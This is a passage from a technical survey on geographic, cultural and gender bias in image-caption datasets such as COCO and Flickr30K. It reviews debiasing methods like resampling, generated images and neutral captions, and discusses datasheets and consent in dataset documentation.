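COCO's annotations do not include locations, but researchers can recover some from geotags, the coordinates a camera or uploader attaches to a picture. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, looked up locations on Flickr for pictures in COCO, ImageNet and OpenImages. All three datasets had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations. The study maps where the pictures cluster but gives no percentages by country.

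Combining two other studies gives a rough estimate that 83 per cent of COCO's pictures of people come from North America and Europe, provided that the pictures with known locations are typical. Wang and colleagues used the REVISE tool to measure how many images of lighter- and darker-skinned people came from those continents, and Dora Zhao's team counted the images of each group.

Flickr as a whole has a similar imbalance. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes 4.2 million photographs with known locations, published on Flickr between 2004 and 2014, the year COCO came out. Only 18 per cent of them are from Asia, South America and Africa combined.

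Geotags can mislead because people use them more in some countries than in others. For *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched Flickr for the names of 54 African countries. A quarter of the results for South Africa had geotags, compared with 7 per cent of those for Rwanda. Rwanda has about half as many pictures as South Africa among all the search results, but only about a seventh as many among those with geotags.

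Other researchers have used text instead. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues were able to infer countries for about 2 million of OpenImages' 9 million pictures from web addresses and accompanying text. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), Basu, Bahl and colleagues used captions to infer countries for pictures in three much larger web collections. A language model picked out place names, looked them up in a geographical database and chose a country. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91 per cent of its answers were right, and it found 93 per cent of the locations.

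The table gives shares of the pictures that each method could locate.

| Collection | Clue | Share of located pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | Web addresses and text | United States 32%, India 2%, China 1% |
| ImageNet | Web addresses and text | United States 45%, India 2.1%, China 1% |
| Flickr, 2004–2014 | Geotags | Asia 12.1%, South America 4.2%, Africa 1.6% |
| Three web collections | English captions | United States, United Kingdom and Canada 48%, Africa 3.8%, South America 1.8% |

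More than half of the captions that Basu and colleagues examined named no location. In one of the collections, 83 per cent of captions about kitchens named no location, compared with 20 per cent of captions about flags, so the method can locate a larger share of pictures for some subjects than for others. It would probably locate few of COCO's pictures, because the caption writers saw them without context and could rarely tell where they were taken.

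The evidence that COCO is short of non-Western photographs is direct but rough. For Flickr30K, the same conclusion is an inference from COCO and from Flickr in general.

A photograph from Africa may also show an outsider's view. Naggita and colleagues found that foreigners took most of the African pictures they analysed, while local people took most of those from a few European countries. They classified photographers by the home location in their Flickr profiles, which can mislabel an emigrant visiting home as a foreigner. They did not trace the photographers of COCO's pictures, so applying the finding to COCO is also an inference, but a reasonable one because all of COCO's pictures come from Flickr.

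### Recognising household objects

DeVries and colleagues also tested whether image-recognition systems work equally well around the world. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. They gave 20,455 pictures of 117 kinds of items, such as soap, stoves and toothbrushes, to five commercial services and one network trained on public data. Annotators in the United States judged whether any of a system's first five labels matched the item.

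Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems identified soap in a Nepalese home as food. Accuracy also rose with income among the 2,221 pictures from India, so differences between countries do not explain the whole gap between poorer and richer homes.

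Shankar and colleagues had found a similar problem with pictures of people. They asked workers in Hyderabad to search the web for pictures from their own communities, and a classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms in these pictures "chain mail".

Neither study retrained a model on a more balanced set of pictures, so they show a gap but not its cause. They also did not test any model known to have been trained on COCO.

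More recent models still have the gap. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a general-purpose image model and compares it with two older models by household income and region. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 90.7 |

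The gap in error rates between pictures from low-income and high-income homes fell from 26.9 percentage points with SEERv2 to 21.3 with DINOv3. But DINOv3's error rate is still more than three times as high on pictures from low-income homes (30.4 per cent against 9.1), a slightly higher ratio than SEERv2's. The gap is wider than the one DeVries and colleagues measured, but they grouped incomes differently, so this does not mean that recognition has become less equal since 2019.

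*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how models will perform on unfamiliar data, reports the opposite trend on Dollar Street, with better models gaining more accuracy on pictures from richer homes. But its test covers only incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month, which leaves out the poorest households, and its figures for each income group are correlations, not gains in accuracy. The DINOv3 results are better evidence because they give accuracies directly.

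### English names for things

Some of the apparent errors on Dollar Street come from its labels. In poorer homes, the label "refrigerator" can refer to pots and pans that people use to keep things cool. The answer "pot" would be correct for such a picture but would probably be marked wrong.

DeVries and colleagues attribute part of the gap to searching for pictures in English. Some clothes, events and household items have no English name, and even an exact translation can bring up different pictures. When they searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi, the results were visibly different. Basu and colleagues found that the language of the captions also affects which countries appear. In one web collection, South America accounts for 26.4 per cent of the Spanish captions that were linked to a place, compared with 1.8 per cent of the English ones.

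A list of categories can also include things that many people never see. Shankar's workers in Hyderabad struggled to find pictures from their own communities for labels such as "infielder", a position in baseball.

COCO's makers drew on frequent English words for their list of objects, which includes forks, knives, spoons, baseball bats and hot dogs but not chopsticks. The effect of such omissions on a model's performance is inferred from Dollar Street and the other collections. A missing category matters less for COCO's captions than for its object labels, because caption writers were free to mention chopsticks.

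One remedy is to label objects by their function. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) does this for 270 of Dollar Street's topics. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of function, and 21 people in seven countries checked them. A refrigerator and a pot that keeps food cool can then count as equivalent. This helps when searching for ways to store food, but a model that outlines objects must still distinguish the two because they look nothing alike.

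### The same pictures in English, German and Dutch

The captions in Flickr8K, which Flickr30K extends, came only from workers in the United States. Asking people elsewhere to describe the same pictures can show how much this matters. For *Multi30K*, Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016) collected 155,070 German descriptions of Flickr30K's images from people who had not seen the English captions. They also had 31,014 English captions professionally translated, but these translations carry over whatever the American writers noticed or guessed.

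Van Miltenburg and colleagues collected Dutch descriptions in the same way and compared them with the German and English ones on 1,014 images, using five descriptions per image in each language. The descriptions were similar in many ways, including how they marked ethnicity. Dutch and German writers called someone white only to distinguish that person from someone else in the picture, and the English captions follow the same pattern with five exceptions.

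Writers in every language also made guesses about the people in the pictures. English, German and Dutch writers all suggested that an older woman in one picture was a grandmother. A German writer described two flight attendants in trouser suits as lesbians.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues also report that English, German and Dutch writers used negations, such as "without a shirt", at about the same rate, but their counts do not fit this well. They found 27 negations in the English descriptions, 20 in the German and 11 in the Dutch. If English and Dutch writers were equally likely to use negations, a difference this large would occur less than 2% of the time.

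What did change was how precisely writers could name things:

- Three Dutch writers recognised Paris or one of its monuments in a picture of the Tuileries Garden. None of the Germans or Americans did, and one American thought it showed the Washington Monument.
- Two Americans recognised a Denver Broncos shirt, and three described the scene as tailgating, a party in a stadium car park. The European writers identified neither.
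- All five Dutch writers and two Germans recognised a Dutch street organ. Americans wrote about a yellow truck, a strange wooden trailer and an unusual vehicle.
- At least one Dutch writer mistook American football for rugby in each of seven pictures. At least one American called rugby soccer or football in each of three.

These examples show that familiarity can matter, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose them after looking through the images. Familiarity also doesn't explain why no German recognised the Tuileries, which is nearer to Germany than to the United States. Still, a system trained on English captions, with its output translated into Dutch, would have no good way to learn the word for a street organ.

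The comparison gives direct evidence that Flickr30K's captions reflect what Americans know. It provides less evidence about non-Western scenes, since all three groups of writers live in Western countries. For COCO, van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a Japanese project whose workers kept calling the pictures "foreign" or "overseas" until the researchers told them not to. They also cite a Flickr8K picture of a woman whom English writers called Asian and Chinese writers called middle-aged.

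Outsiders therefore describe these pictures differently. But the evidence that they describe non-Western scenes badly in COCO and Flickr30K is mostly individual examples, such as a Flickr30K caption writer calling marchers "Oriental people".

### A collection sampled by language region

Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022), in *Crossmodal-3600*, tried to broaden both the pictures and the captions. They chose 36 languages and took 100 OpenImages photographs for each, if possible from an area where people speak it. They started with the languages that had the fewest suitable pictures. When an area had no more suitable pictures, the program searched elsewhere in a country where the language is spoken, then on the same continent, then anywhere in the world.

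This worked for most languages, but all 100 pictures for Hindi came from the worldwide pool because the program had already assigned the local ones to Bengali and Telugu. Testing a model on the "Hindi" pictures alone therefore does not measure how well it describes places where people speak Hindi.

Annotators wrote 261,375 captions, working directly in each language instead of translating. Thapliyal and colleagues wanted them to remember a consistent style but not the wording, so the annotators first rated English captions for 15 pictures at a time, then described the same pictures without seeing the English. The English captions came from a model trained to write like COCO's annotators. They may also have taught the annotators what COCO's writers consider worth mentioning, so the collection could understate differences between languages.

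A model trained on COCO captions and their machine translations scored 0.856 on CIDEr when tested on English captions from COCO, but only 0.297 on those from Crossmodal-3600. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because COCO has five human captions per picture and Crossmodal-3600 has two in English.

It is fairer to compare scores on the same test. When the model first trained on 3.3 million captioned web pictures, its score on Crossmodal-3600 nearly doubled, to 0.584, while its COCO score rose only to 0.980. Training on COCO alone therefore left out a lot that a model needs for a broader set of pictures. But the web collection is about 29 times as large as COCO, so its size may have helped as much as its variety.

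### Whether languages differ in content

In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) used Crossmodal-3600 to test whether captions in different languages mention different things. They translated captions from six languages into English with GPT-4, and native speakers judged that the translations preserved 98 per cent of the important visual information. They then used a language model to turn each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations. For example, "A red cup on a table" has two objects (cup and table), one attribute (red) and one relation (on).

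They merged the graphs for each picture, so anything that appeared in several captions was counted once. Sets of captions in three languages contained an average of 4.35 objects, 46 per cent more than the 2.98 in single-language sets. The three-language sets also contained 66 per cent more relations and 67 per cent more attributes.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of language. Most languages in Crossmodal-3600 have only two captions per picture, so Ye and colleagues seem to have compared two captions in one language with three captions in different languages. A third caption in the same language could add as much as 50 per cent, if it overlapped with the other two as little as possible. That could account for all the extra objects, but not for all the extra relations and attributes.

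Ye and colleagues also tested captions that two models, LLaVA and a Google service, wrote in several languages. Here they could compare equal numbers of captions, and sets that mixed languages still named 22 per cent more objects, 19 per cent more relations and 20 per cent more attributes than sets in one language. To check that the extra objects were in the pictures, they counted only those that Visual Genome's annotators had also listed. With the Google service, a set in English, French and Chinese named 24 per cent more of these objects than three English captions.

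The differences also affect what a model learns. Ye and colleagues trained copies of one captioning model on Google's captions, translated into English, using a different original language for each copy. On the SPICE metric, the copy trained on captions originally in English scored 0.271 on new captions from English and between 0.218 and 0.232 on those from other languages. Each of the seven languages had its highest score from the copy trained on it. A copy trained on all seven scored at least 0.233 on every language.

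Differences between human captions are harder to explain because each language had its own annotators. A difference between French and Chinese captions may reflect the habits of the two teams as well as their languages or cultures. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) studies the same collection in more languages, using software to identify what each caption mentions.

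### Recent tests on culturally specific pictures

Ordinary caption scores do not measure whether a model can identify a garment or a ritual, so researchers have designed tests that do. In *The Power of Many* (2024), Bai, Borah and colleagues had three copies of LLaVA play curious people from China, India and Romania. The three copies discussed each picture for three rounds, and another copy summarised the conversation as a caption. The test used 2,832 pictures meant to represent the three countries.

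The group's captions contained an average of 26 different words from a list of cultural terms, compared with 14 to 15 for a single copy of LLaVA and 15.6 for the best human writers. But the score doesn't check whether the words are right, and longer captions have room for more of them. The copies share the same training, so the discussion can bring out knowledge that LLaVA already has but cannot add any. 2,417 of the pictures, none of them from India, came from a dataset of common objects, so many may contain little that is specific to a culture.

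Expert judgement is a better test of accuracy. For *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (2026), two textile researchers, a museum archivist and two graduate researchers rated captions for 80 pictures of traditional Indonesian clothes. The pictures came from eight provinces that were not in the training data of the adapted model, which retrieves relevant information before it writes a caption. On a scale from 1 to 5 for cultural accuracy, the adapted model averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for InstructBLIP and 3.1 for BLIP. BLIP's captions scored higher for fluency, at 3.8, so a caption can read well but describe the culture inaccurately. The two comparison models are several years old, and a current general-purpose model might do much better.

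Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, tested how five newer models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, described photographs of 374 museum objects. An image generator made a picture from each description, and another model then predicted the object's culture without access to the description. It was correct for 55 to 59 per cent of the generated pictures, depending on which model wrote the description, and for 52 per cent of the original photographs.

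Descriptions can make an object look more typical of its culture than it does in a photograph. In some cases, details changed in the generated pictures. For example, a figure that had faced the viewer was shown from behind. The exact object could be identified from only 0.49 per cent of the generated pictures, but the rate for the original photographs was also low, at 2.67 per cent.

Museum curators' descriptions had a similar weakness. Among the 230 objects with both kinds of description, the right culture was recognisable from the photograph but not from the curators' description for 11.7 per cent. For the models' descriptions, the figure was between 9.1 and 11.7 per cent. The models' descriptions more often made an object's culture recognisable when the photograph had not.

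The model guessed correctly for 86 per cent of the generated pictures of East Asian objects but only 33 per cent of those of objects from the Americas, so the results do not follow a simple divide between Western and non-Western cultures. Museums record 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as American, and the model often mistook them for European work. It did even worse on the original photographs, with 25 per cent correct, so the descriptions did not cause the problem.

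## Rebalancing the images and rewriting the captions

COCO has more pictures of men than of women, so an obvious remedy is to delete some pictures of men or repeat some pictures of women. But equal totals do not make each object appear equally often with both genders. Suppose a dataset has 300 pictures of men and 100 of women, and someone deletes 200 of the pictures of men at random:

| | Before: men / women | After: men / women |
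|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 300 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| With a skateboard | 90 / 10 | 30 / 10 |
| With an umbrella | 30 / 30 | 10 / 30 |

Skateboards still lean towards men. Umbrellas, which started out balanced, now lean just as strongly towards women.

Deleting selected pictures can balance each object separately, but combinations of objects can still reveal gender. Suppose half of the men appear with both a dog and a frisbee and the other half with neither, while half of the women appear with only a dog and the other half with only a frisbee. Each object appears with half of the men and half of the women, but a model that considers the two objects together can identify the gender every time.

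COCO's 80 object categories form 3,160 pairs and more than 10²⁴ possible combinations of any size, but the 2017 training set has only 118,287 images. Many combinations will appear with only one gender, and deleting images can balance those only by removing the combinations entirely.

### Balancing COCO object by object

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Tianlu Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) removed COCO images until no object appeared with one gender much more often than with the other. They then trained a network to recognise objects and measured leakage, the percentage of images for which a classifier correctly guesses a person's gender from a list of objects. Random guessing gives 50%.

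They measured leakage for both the true object labels and the network's output. To calculate amplification, they added random errors to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the network, then subtracted the leakage of the altered labels from that of the network's output.

| Largest imbalance allowed for any object | Men / women | Leakage, true labels | Leakage, network | Amplification | Mean average precision |
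|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16,225 / 6,601 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 58.2 |
| 3 to 1 | 10,876 / 6,598 | 62.0 | 67.8 | 10.3 | 57.0 |
| 2 to 1 | 8,885 / 6,588 | 56.8 | 64.5 | 9.7 | 56.2 |
| Nearly equal | 3,078 / 3,078 | 53.2 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 48.2 |

(Exact balance proved infeasible. The last row allows a ratio of 1.08 to 1.)

In the nearly equal set, the network's output still reveals a good deal about gender, even though the true labels reveal almost nothing. Tianlu Wang and colleagues suspect that the network uses unlabelled parts of the images. For example, a dataset might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, often with children nearby. A network could learn to predict cooking from the presence of children. If children appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the network will then predict cooking too often for women.

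They conclude that balancing does not meaningfully reduce amplification. But it did reduce the network's total leakage from 70.5 to 63.2, about a third of the way to chance. Most of that reduction came with the 2 to 1 limit, which lowered precision by only two points. Near-equality lowered it by ten points, probably because almost three quarters of the images had to be discarded.

The amplification figures may also be too high. The classifier received the network's numerical score for each object but only a yes or no for each true label. Scores carry more detail, so they could reveal more about gender even if the network were no more biased than the labels.

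Changing the training method worked better than deleting pictures. Tianlu Wang and colleagues trained a second network to detect gender from the first network's internal representation, and trained the first to make gender harder to detect. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 on the full set of images, and precision fell by about two points.

### Replacing the people in the pictures

An image generator can balance backgrounds across genders without anyone labelling them. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) blanked out the main people in COCO images and had a generator fill the gap once with men and once with women, so each background appears equally often with both. The generator made 30 candidates for each gender, and software chose the one that best matched the caption and preserved the original objects and colours.

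The researchers trained three captioning models on these images and compared them with models trained on resampled photographs. Over-sampling repeats pictures from the smaller group, and sub-sampling deletes pictures from the larger one. The table gives two scores for each model:

- The ratio comes from test pictures with the people hidden. It divides the number of captions that mention the more frequent gender by the number that mention the other, so 1 is ideal.
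- LIC measures how much more the captions reveal about gender than human captions do, and 0 is ideal.

| Training images | ClipCap: ratio / LIC | BLIP-2: ratio / LIC | Transformer: ratio / LIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 / 2.2 | 5.7 / 4.7 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
| Over-sampled | 3.2 / 3.5 | 3.8 / 3.0 | 4.1 / 1.6 |
| Sub-sampled | 1.4 / 4.1 | 1.4 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.9 |
| Original plus generated | 2.5 / 1.7 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 2.6 / 1.5 |
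| Generated only | 1.3 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 2.5 | 1.4 / 0.5 |

Sub-sampling did well on the ratio but much less well on LIC. The ratio measures whether a model defaults to one gender, not whether it relies on stereotypes. A model that wrote "woman" for every hidden person in a kitchen and "man" for every one on a sports field could still get a perfect ratio.

Training only on generated people improved both scores for all three models. It lowered METEOR, another measure of similarity to human captions, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.9 for sub-sampling. The LIC results deserve some caution because the score depends heavily on the sentence encoder.

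Mixing real and generated images worked less well. The researchers added only the gender missing from each photograph, and since most photographs show men, most of the generated people were women. The models seem to have learned to associate traces of the generator with women. When the researchers regenerated one body part, such as a hand, in the test pictures, ClipCap trained on the mixed images went from predicting 2.5 men for every woman to 0.8. When it had trained only on generated people, the ratio fell only from 1.7 to 1.6.

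The generated pictures differ from the originals in more than gender. People who compared 300 originals with the versions selected by the software judged the objects near the person similar in 57 per cent of cases and their colours similar in 46 per cent. Without this selection, the figures were 9 and 7 per cent.

### Test sets with unusual pairings

COCO's test images have much the same skew as its training images, so a model can score well by guessing "man" for every skateboarder. Tang and colleagues built two alternatives, COCO-GB V1 and V2. V1 keeps the usual training images but tests on 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, selected so that each object appears about equally often with both. V2 divides the whole dataset again and reverses the usual pairings of gender and object by moving unusual ones, such as women with skateboards, into a test set of 10,000 images.

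On average, captioning models named the wrong gender in 7.7 per cent of the original test pictures and 12.1 per cent of those in V1. Tang and colleagues conclude that the original test understates gender bias. But V1 also has a larger share of women, and the models got the gender wrong for 16.7 per cent of the women in V1 and 7.7 per cent of the men. If V1 had three men for every woman, as COCO does overall, the same error rates would average about 10 per cent. Roughly half of the increase may therefore come from testing on a larger share of women rather than from changing the objects around them.

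The usual quality scores did not reflect these errors. One model misnamed 26.8 per cent of the women but had a competitive CIDEr score. Training models directly to raise CIDEr raised the error rate for women in three of four models, by an average of 5.1 percentage points.

Tang and colleagues also tried further training on 4,000 pictures of each gender. In one model, the share of women misnamed fell only from 25.1 to 24.3 per cent, while the share of men misnamed rose from 4.4 to 7.4 per cent. Hendricks and colleagues had also found little benefit from using equal numbers of each gender.

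A different training method helped more. It hides whatever part of the picture the model used to choose the gender word, then trains the model to write a gender-neutral caption from the rest. If the model used a laptop, hiding the laptop makes the caption worse, so the model learns to use the person instead. This method cut errors for women to 16.9 per cent without raising those for men.

### Balancing the examples for newer models

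With newer models, users can balance the captioned examples in the prompt instead of balancing the training data. Xiang and colleagues found that this narrows the gap in error rates between women and men but doesn't close it. When the prompt had eight examples of men, Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 1.88 percentage points higher for women than for men. With four examples of each gender the gap was 0.75 points, and with no examples it was 0.09.

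Researchers also balanced the collection from which software picked examples similar to each new picture. This removed only part of the bias, because the most similar pictures can still show mostly one gender.

Another test kept the example captions but replaced the photographs with generated images. Among captions that mentioned gender, the gap between men and women narrowed for three of four models, though by less than one percentage point. For most of the models, the captions also mentioned gender less often.

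### Training on gender-neutral captions

Bhargava left the pictures alone and changed the captions. The method separates describing the scene from identifying gender:

1. Replace gendered words in COCO's captions. "Man" and "woman" become "person", "boy" and "girl" become "youngster", and "his" and "her" become "its".
2. Train a captioning model on the result.
3. Train a separate classifier to label people male, female or indeterminate from pictures cropped to the person.
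4. Put gendered words back into the finished captions where the classifier identifies a gender.

For a caption about one person, step 4 uses the largest person in the picture. For a group, it uses up to six people and adds a gendered word only if they all receive the same label.

The neutral model's captions had a BLEU score of 0.293, the same as a standard model's captions after Bhargava had made those gender-neutral too. Not learning gendered words therefore did little harm to the quality of the captions.

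The separate classifier correctly identified 83.3 per cent of women, compared with 66.3 per cent for the standard captioning model. Both models correctly identified about 86 per cent of men. The share of women labelled as men fell from 25 per cent with the captioning model to 12 per cent with the classifier.

The classifier did much worse when gender was unclear, assigning a gender to 70 of 133 such people. Some of those labels may have been reasonable, because Bhargava counted a person's gender as indeterminate if at least four caption writers had used neutral words, and the writers may have chosen those words even when the person's gender was apparent. The classifier also had an advantage over ordinary software because it used COCO's hand-made outlines and boxes to find the people.

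With gender added back, BLEU on the full test set was slightly lower than the standard model's (0.280 against 0.286). But it was higher on images with unusual pairings, such as women with snowboards: 0.288 against 0.261 for 113 images of women, and 0.292 against 0.277 for 69 images of men. These sets are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that relies on stereotypes does better when the test images fit them.

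### Correcting biased captions

LIBRA keeps the original captioning model and rewrites its output. To train the rewriter, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, deliberately made COCO's human captions more biased. They did this in two ways, sometimes combining them:

- Changing the gender to fit the scene: a classifier guesses gender from the rest of the caption, and if it guesses wrongly, the program swaps the gendered word. A woman in a tie might become a man in a tie.
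- Changing the scene to fit the gender: a language model replaces some of the other words, and the program keeps the new caption if it makes the gender clearly easier to guess.

The rewriter then learns to recover the human caption from the picture and the biased version. Afterwards it can correct captions from any model.

Hirota and colleagues applied LIBRA to nine captioning models. LIC fell for all nine, and gender error rates fell for seven. The model with the highest error rate improved most, from 23.6 to 5.7 per cent, but the rate rose from 3.0 to 4.6 per cent for OSCAR and from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent for GRIT. After correction, every model's rate was between 3.9 and 5.7 per cent. LIBRA apparently has an error rate of its own, so it helps models with higher rates and harms those with lower ones.

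To check whether the biased captions mattered, the researchers trained another rewriter on captions with random changes. For one captioning model, this rewriter lowered LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, close to LIBRA's 1.5, but slightly increased gender errors, which LIBRA had reduced. Much of LIBRA's improvement in LIC for that model may therefore come from rewriting in general, but its reduction in gender errors depends on the biased captions.

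LIBRA also shows how BLEU can penalise less stereotyped wording. In a caption about a man in front of an ice cream truck, it changed "standing" to "posing", a word that COCO's writers use more often for women. Hirota and colleagues consider both words accurate, but the caption's BLEU score fell from 79.6 to 47.5 out of 100 because the human-written captions use "standing".

In later tests with the people hidden, LIBRA raised the ratio of the more common gender to the less common one in ClipCap's captions from 2.5 to 6.5, according to *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*. It also made LLaVA guess gender more often in the later BioPro tests. This is probably because every caption in LIBRA's training data contains a gendered word, so it has no examples of when to write "person".

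### Searching with gender-neutral queries

Neutral wording in a search query does not ensure balanced results. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, removed gendered words from COCO and Flickr30K captions and used the edited captions to search the test images. With SCAN, a search model trained on Flickr30K, nearly 70 per cent of the gendered pictures among the first ten results on that dataset showed men.

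The researchers tested two remedies, FairSample and CLIP-clip. FairSample changes the training of SCAN, a model that learns partly by comparing a caption with pictures that do not match it. For gender-neutral captions, FairSample draws these pictures equally from those of men and those of women. CLIP-clip needs no training and deletes the 100 numbers in CLIP's representation of each picture that carry the most information about gender.

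The table shows Bias@10, which is 0 when there are equal numbers of men and women and positive when there are more men. Recall@10 is the percentage of searches that return the right picture among the first ten.

| Method | COCO: Bias@10 | COCO: Recall@10 | Flickr30K: Bias@10 | Flickr30K: Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.251 | 91.0 | 0.396 | 79.1 |
| SCAN with FairSample | 0.235 | 90.9 | 0.354 | 77.7 |
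| CLIP | 0.265 | 88.0 | 0.359 | 93.6 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.206 | 86.0 | 0.295 | 91.3 |

(The COCO figures are averages over sets of 1,000 test images.)

Both methods reduced the imbalance but left most of it in place. They can also reduce search accuracy by more than the drop in Recall@10. With FairSample, the share of Flickr30K searches that ranked the right picture first fell from 41.4 to 35.8 per cent.

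A bias score of zero may also be the wrong goal, because these scores depend partly on the scenes in which men and women appear. Smith and colleagues found this when they tested CLIP-clip on edited pictures.

Jialu Wang and colleagues did find an improvement outside COCO and Flickr30K. They used Google Images results for 100 occupations, with gender labels from human annotators. With CLIP-clip, the average difference between how well an occupation's name matched pictures of men and pictures of women fell by 42 per cent, although the difference grew for doctors and police officers.

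### Whether captions should mention gender

Neutral wording prevents a caption from naming the wrong gender, but it also removes information that some readers want. Bhargava wants models to use gendered words when gender is visible, because people usually do. Blind and low-vision readers have a stronger reason to object to neutral wording, since they cannot check the picture.

In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) studied how screen reader users want image descriptions to deal with race, gender and disability. The participants rely on these descriptions and, because they were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, may also be more likely than most to suffer from wrong ones. According to Hanley and colleagues, these users preferred concrete details unless identity was central to the picture. Bennett and colleagues also warn that image descriptions could amplify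 the biases of people and AI systems.

Other research suggests that demand for information about people is more consistent. According to *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), earlier studies found that blind and low-vision users want to know people's identity and facial expressions in every setting, but hair colour only in some. "Identity" may mean who someone is and not just their gender, so this is weaker evidence for gendered captions than it first appears. The same research found that no single style of description meets everyone's needs.

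These findings concern the descriptions people read, which can be worded differently from the captions that train a model. Bhargava's method, for example, could produce a neutral caption for one reader and add gender for another. A neutral caption would still need concrete details, such as clothes and hair, to match what Bennett's participants preferred.

A compromise is to use neutral words only when a person's gender is unclear. At the rates Lin and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5, applying this rule to all of COCO's hand-labelled images would remove gendered words from about 1,230 captions of images where gender is unclear. A complete ban on gendered words would also remove them from about 8,660 captions of images where gender is clear.

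The compromise therefore keeps most of the information that a ban would remove, and it targets the captions most likely to be guesses. However, it is hard to automate. Bhargava's classifier assigned a gender to more than half of the unclear cases, and BioPro removed some gendered words from clear ones. The rule also would not help someone if every annotator inferred the same wrong gender from their appearance, because COCO's labels would count that person's gender as clear.

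## Documentation and collection with consent

Resampling pictures and neutralising captions both start from an existing dataset. Other researchers want to change how people make datasets, by asking the makers to record what they did and to get permission from the people in the pictures.

### Datasheets and data statements

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a document on how it behaves and what it is for. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Several of them bear on bias:

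- Does the dataset identify groups, for instance by age or gender, and how large is each?
- If it is a sample, does it represent the larger set, for instance in the places it covers?
- Who collected the data, and how were they paid?
- Did the people concerned know about the collection and agree to it?
- Could anything about the contents or the labelling lead to stereotyping later?

Dataset makers are supposed to read all the datasheet questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the answers, because makers benefit mainly from having to think about them. A tool such as REVISE could supply some of the numbers, but not what the annotators were told.

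Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a similar document for language data, with more about the people who produced and annotated it. Their questions, reproduced in HackMD's *datastatement template*, cover the speakers' age, gender, race or ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic status, as well as the demographics of the annotators and of whoever wrote the annotation guidelines. A later version by McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, adds a section on source datasets, which would suit collections such as DeepFashion2 that reuse older pictures.

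COCO and Flickr30K need both a datasheet to cover the people in the pictures and a data statement to cover the people who described them. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that their datasheet questions can miss facts such as an annotator's native language.

### What the documents would contain

The table drafts some answers from public facts. "Unknown" means that there seems to be no public answer.

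| Question | COCO | Flickr30K | DeepFashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the pictures come from? | Flickr searches for pairs of objects, or an object and a scene | Flickr, including six groups chosen for Flickr8K | Forever 21, Mogujie and Google Images |
| Who is shown? | Makers kept no record. Later hand labels: two men for every woman | Unknown | Makers kept no record. One estimate: nine women for every man |
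| Who described the pictures? | Mechanical Turk workers. Age, gender and first language unknown | For Flickr8K, workers in the United States. Age and gender unknown | Retailers, with professional annotators checking. Demographics unknown |
| What were they told about describing people? | No proper names or speech. Nothing on gender or ethnicity | For Flickr8K, no unfounded assumptions | Unknown |
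| Did the people shown agree to this use? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Outsiders can add some of the missing information years later, as Dora Zhao's team did for COCO, but they cannot work out who the caption writers were from the pictures or captions. The dataset makers could have recorded this with little effort at the time, and it would have helped readers interpret the captions.

The consent row is also hard to fill in afterwards. Forever 21's models presumably agreed to appear in the shop's catalogue, but that is different from agreeing to appear in a dataset that others use to train image generators.

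Gebru and colleagues tried writing datasheets for two well-known datasets they had not made, one of faces and one of text. They chose these two largely for their unusually good documentation, but still could not answer every question. A datasheet written for COCO today would have more gaps.

### Whether anyone writes them

None of the three datasets appears to have an official datasheet. COCO's website has pages for downloads, terms of use and leaderboards, but its menu lists no datasheet. Young and colleagues say on their Flickr30K page that they do not own the copyright in the images and provide them only for non-commercial research and education.

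Between 2016 and 2022, MMLab's updates to the DeepFashion page added new benchmarks, body outlines and finer clothing labels, but no description of the people shown. DeepFashion's terms state that the laboratory is "not responsible for the content nor the meaning of these images".

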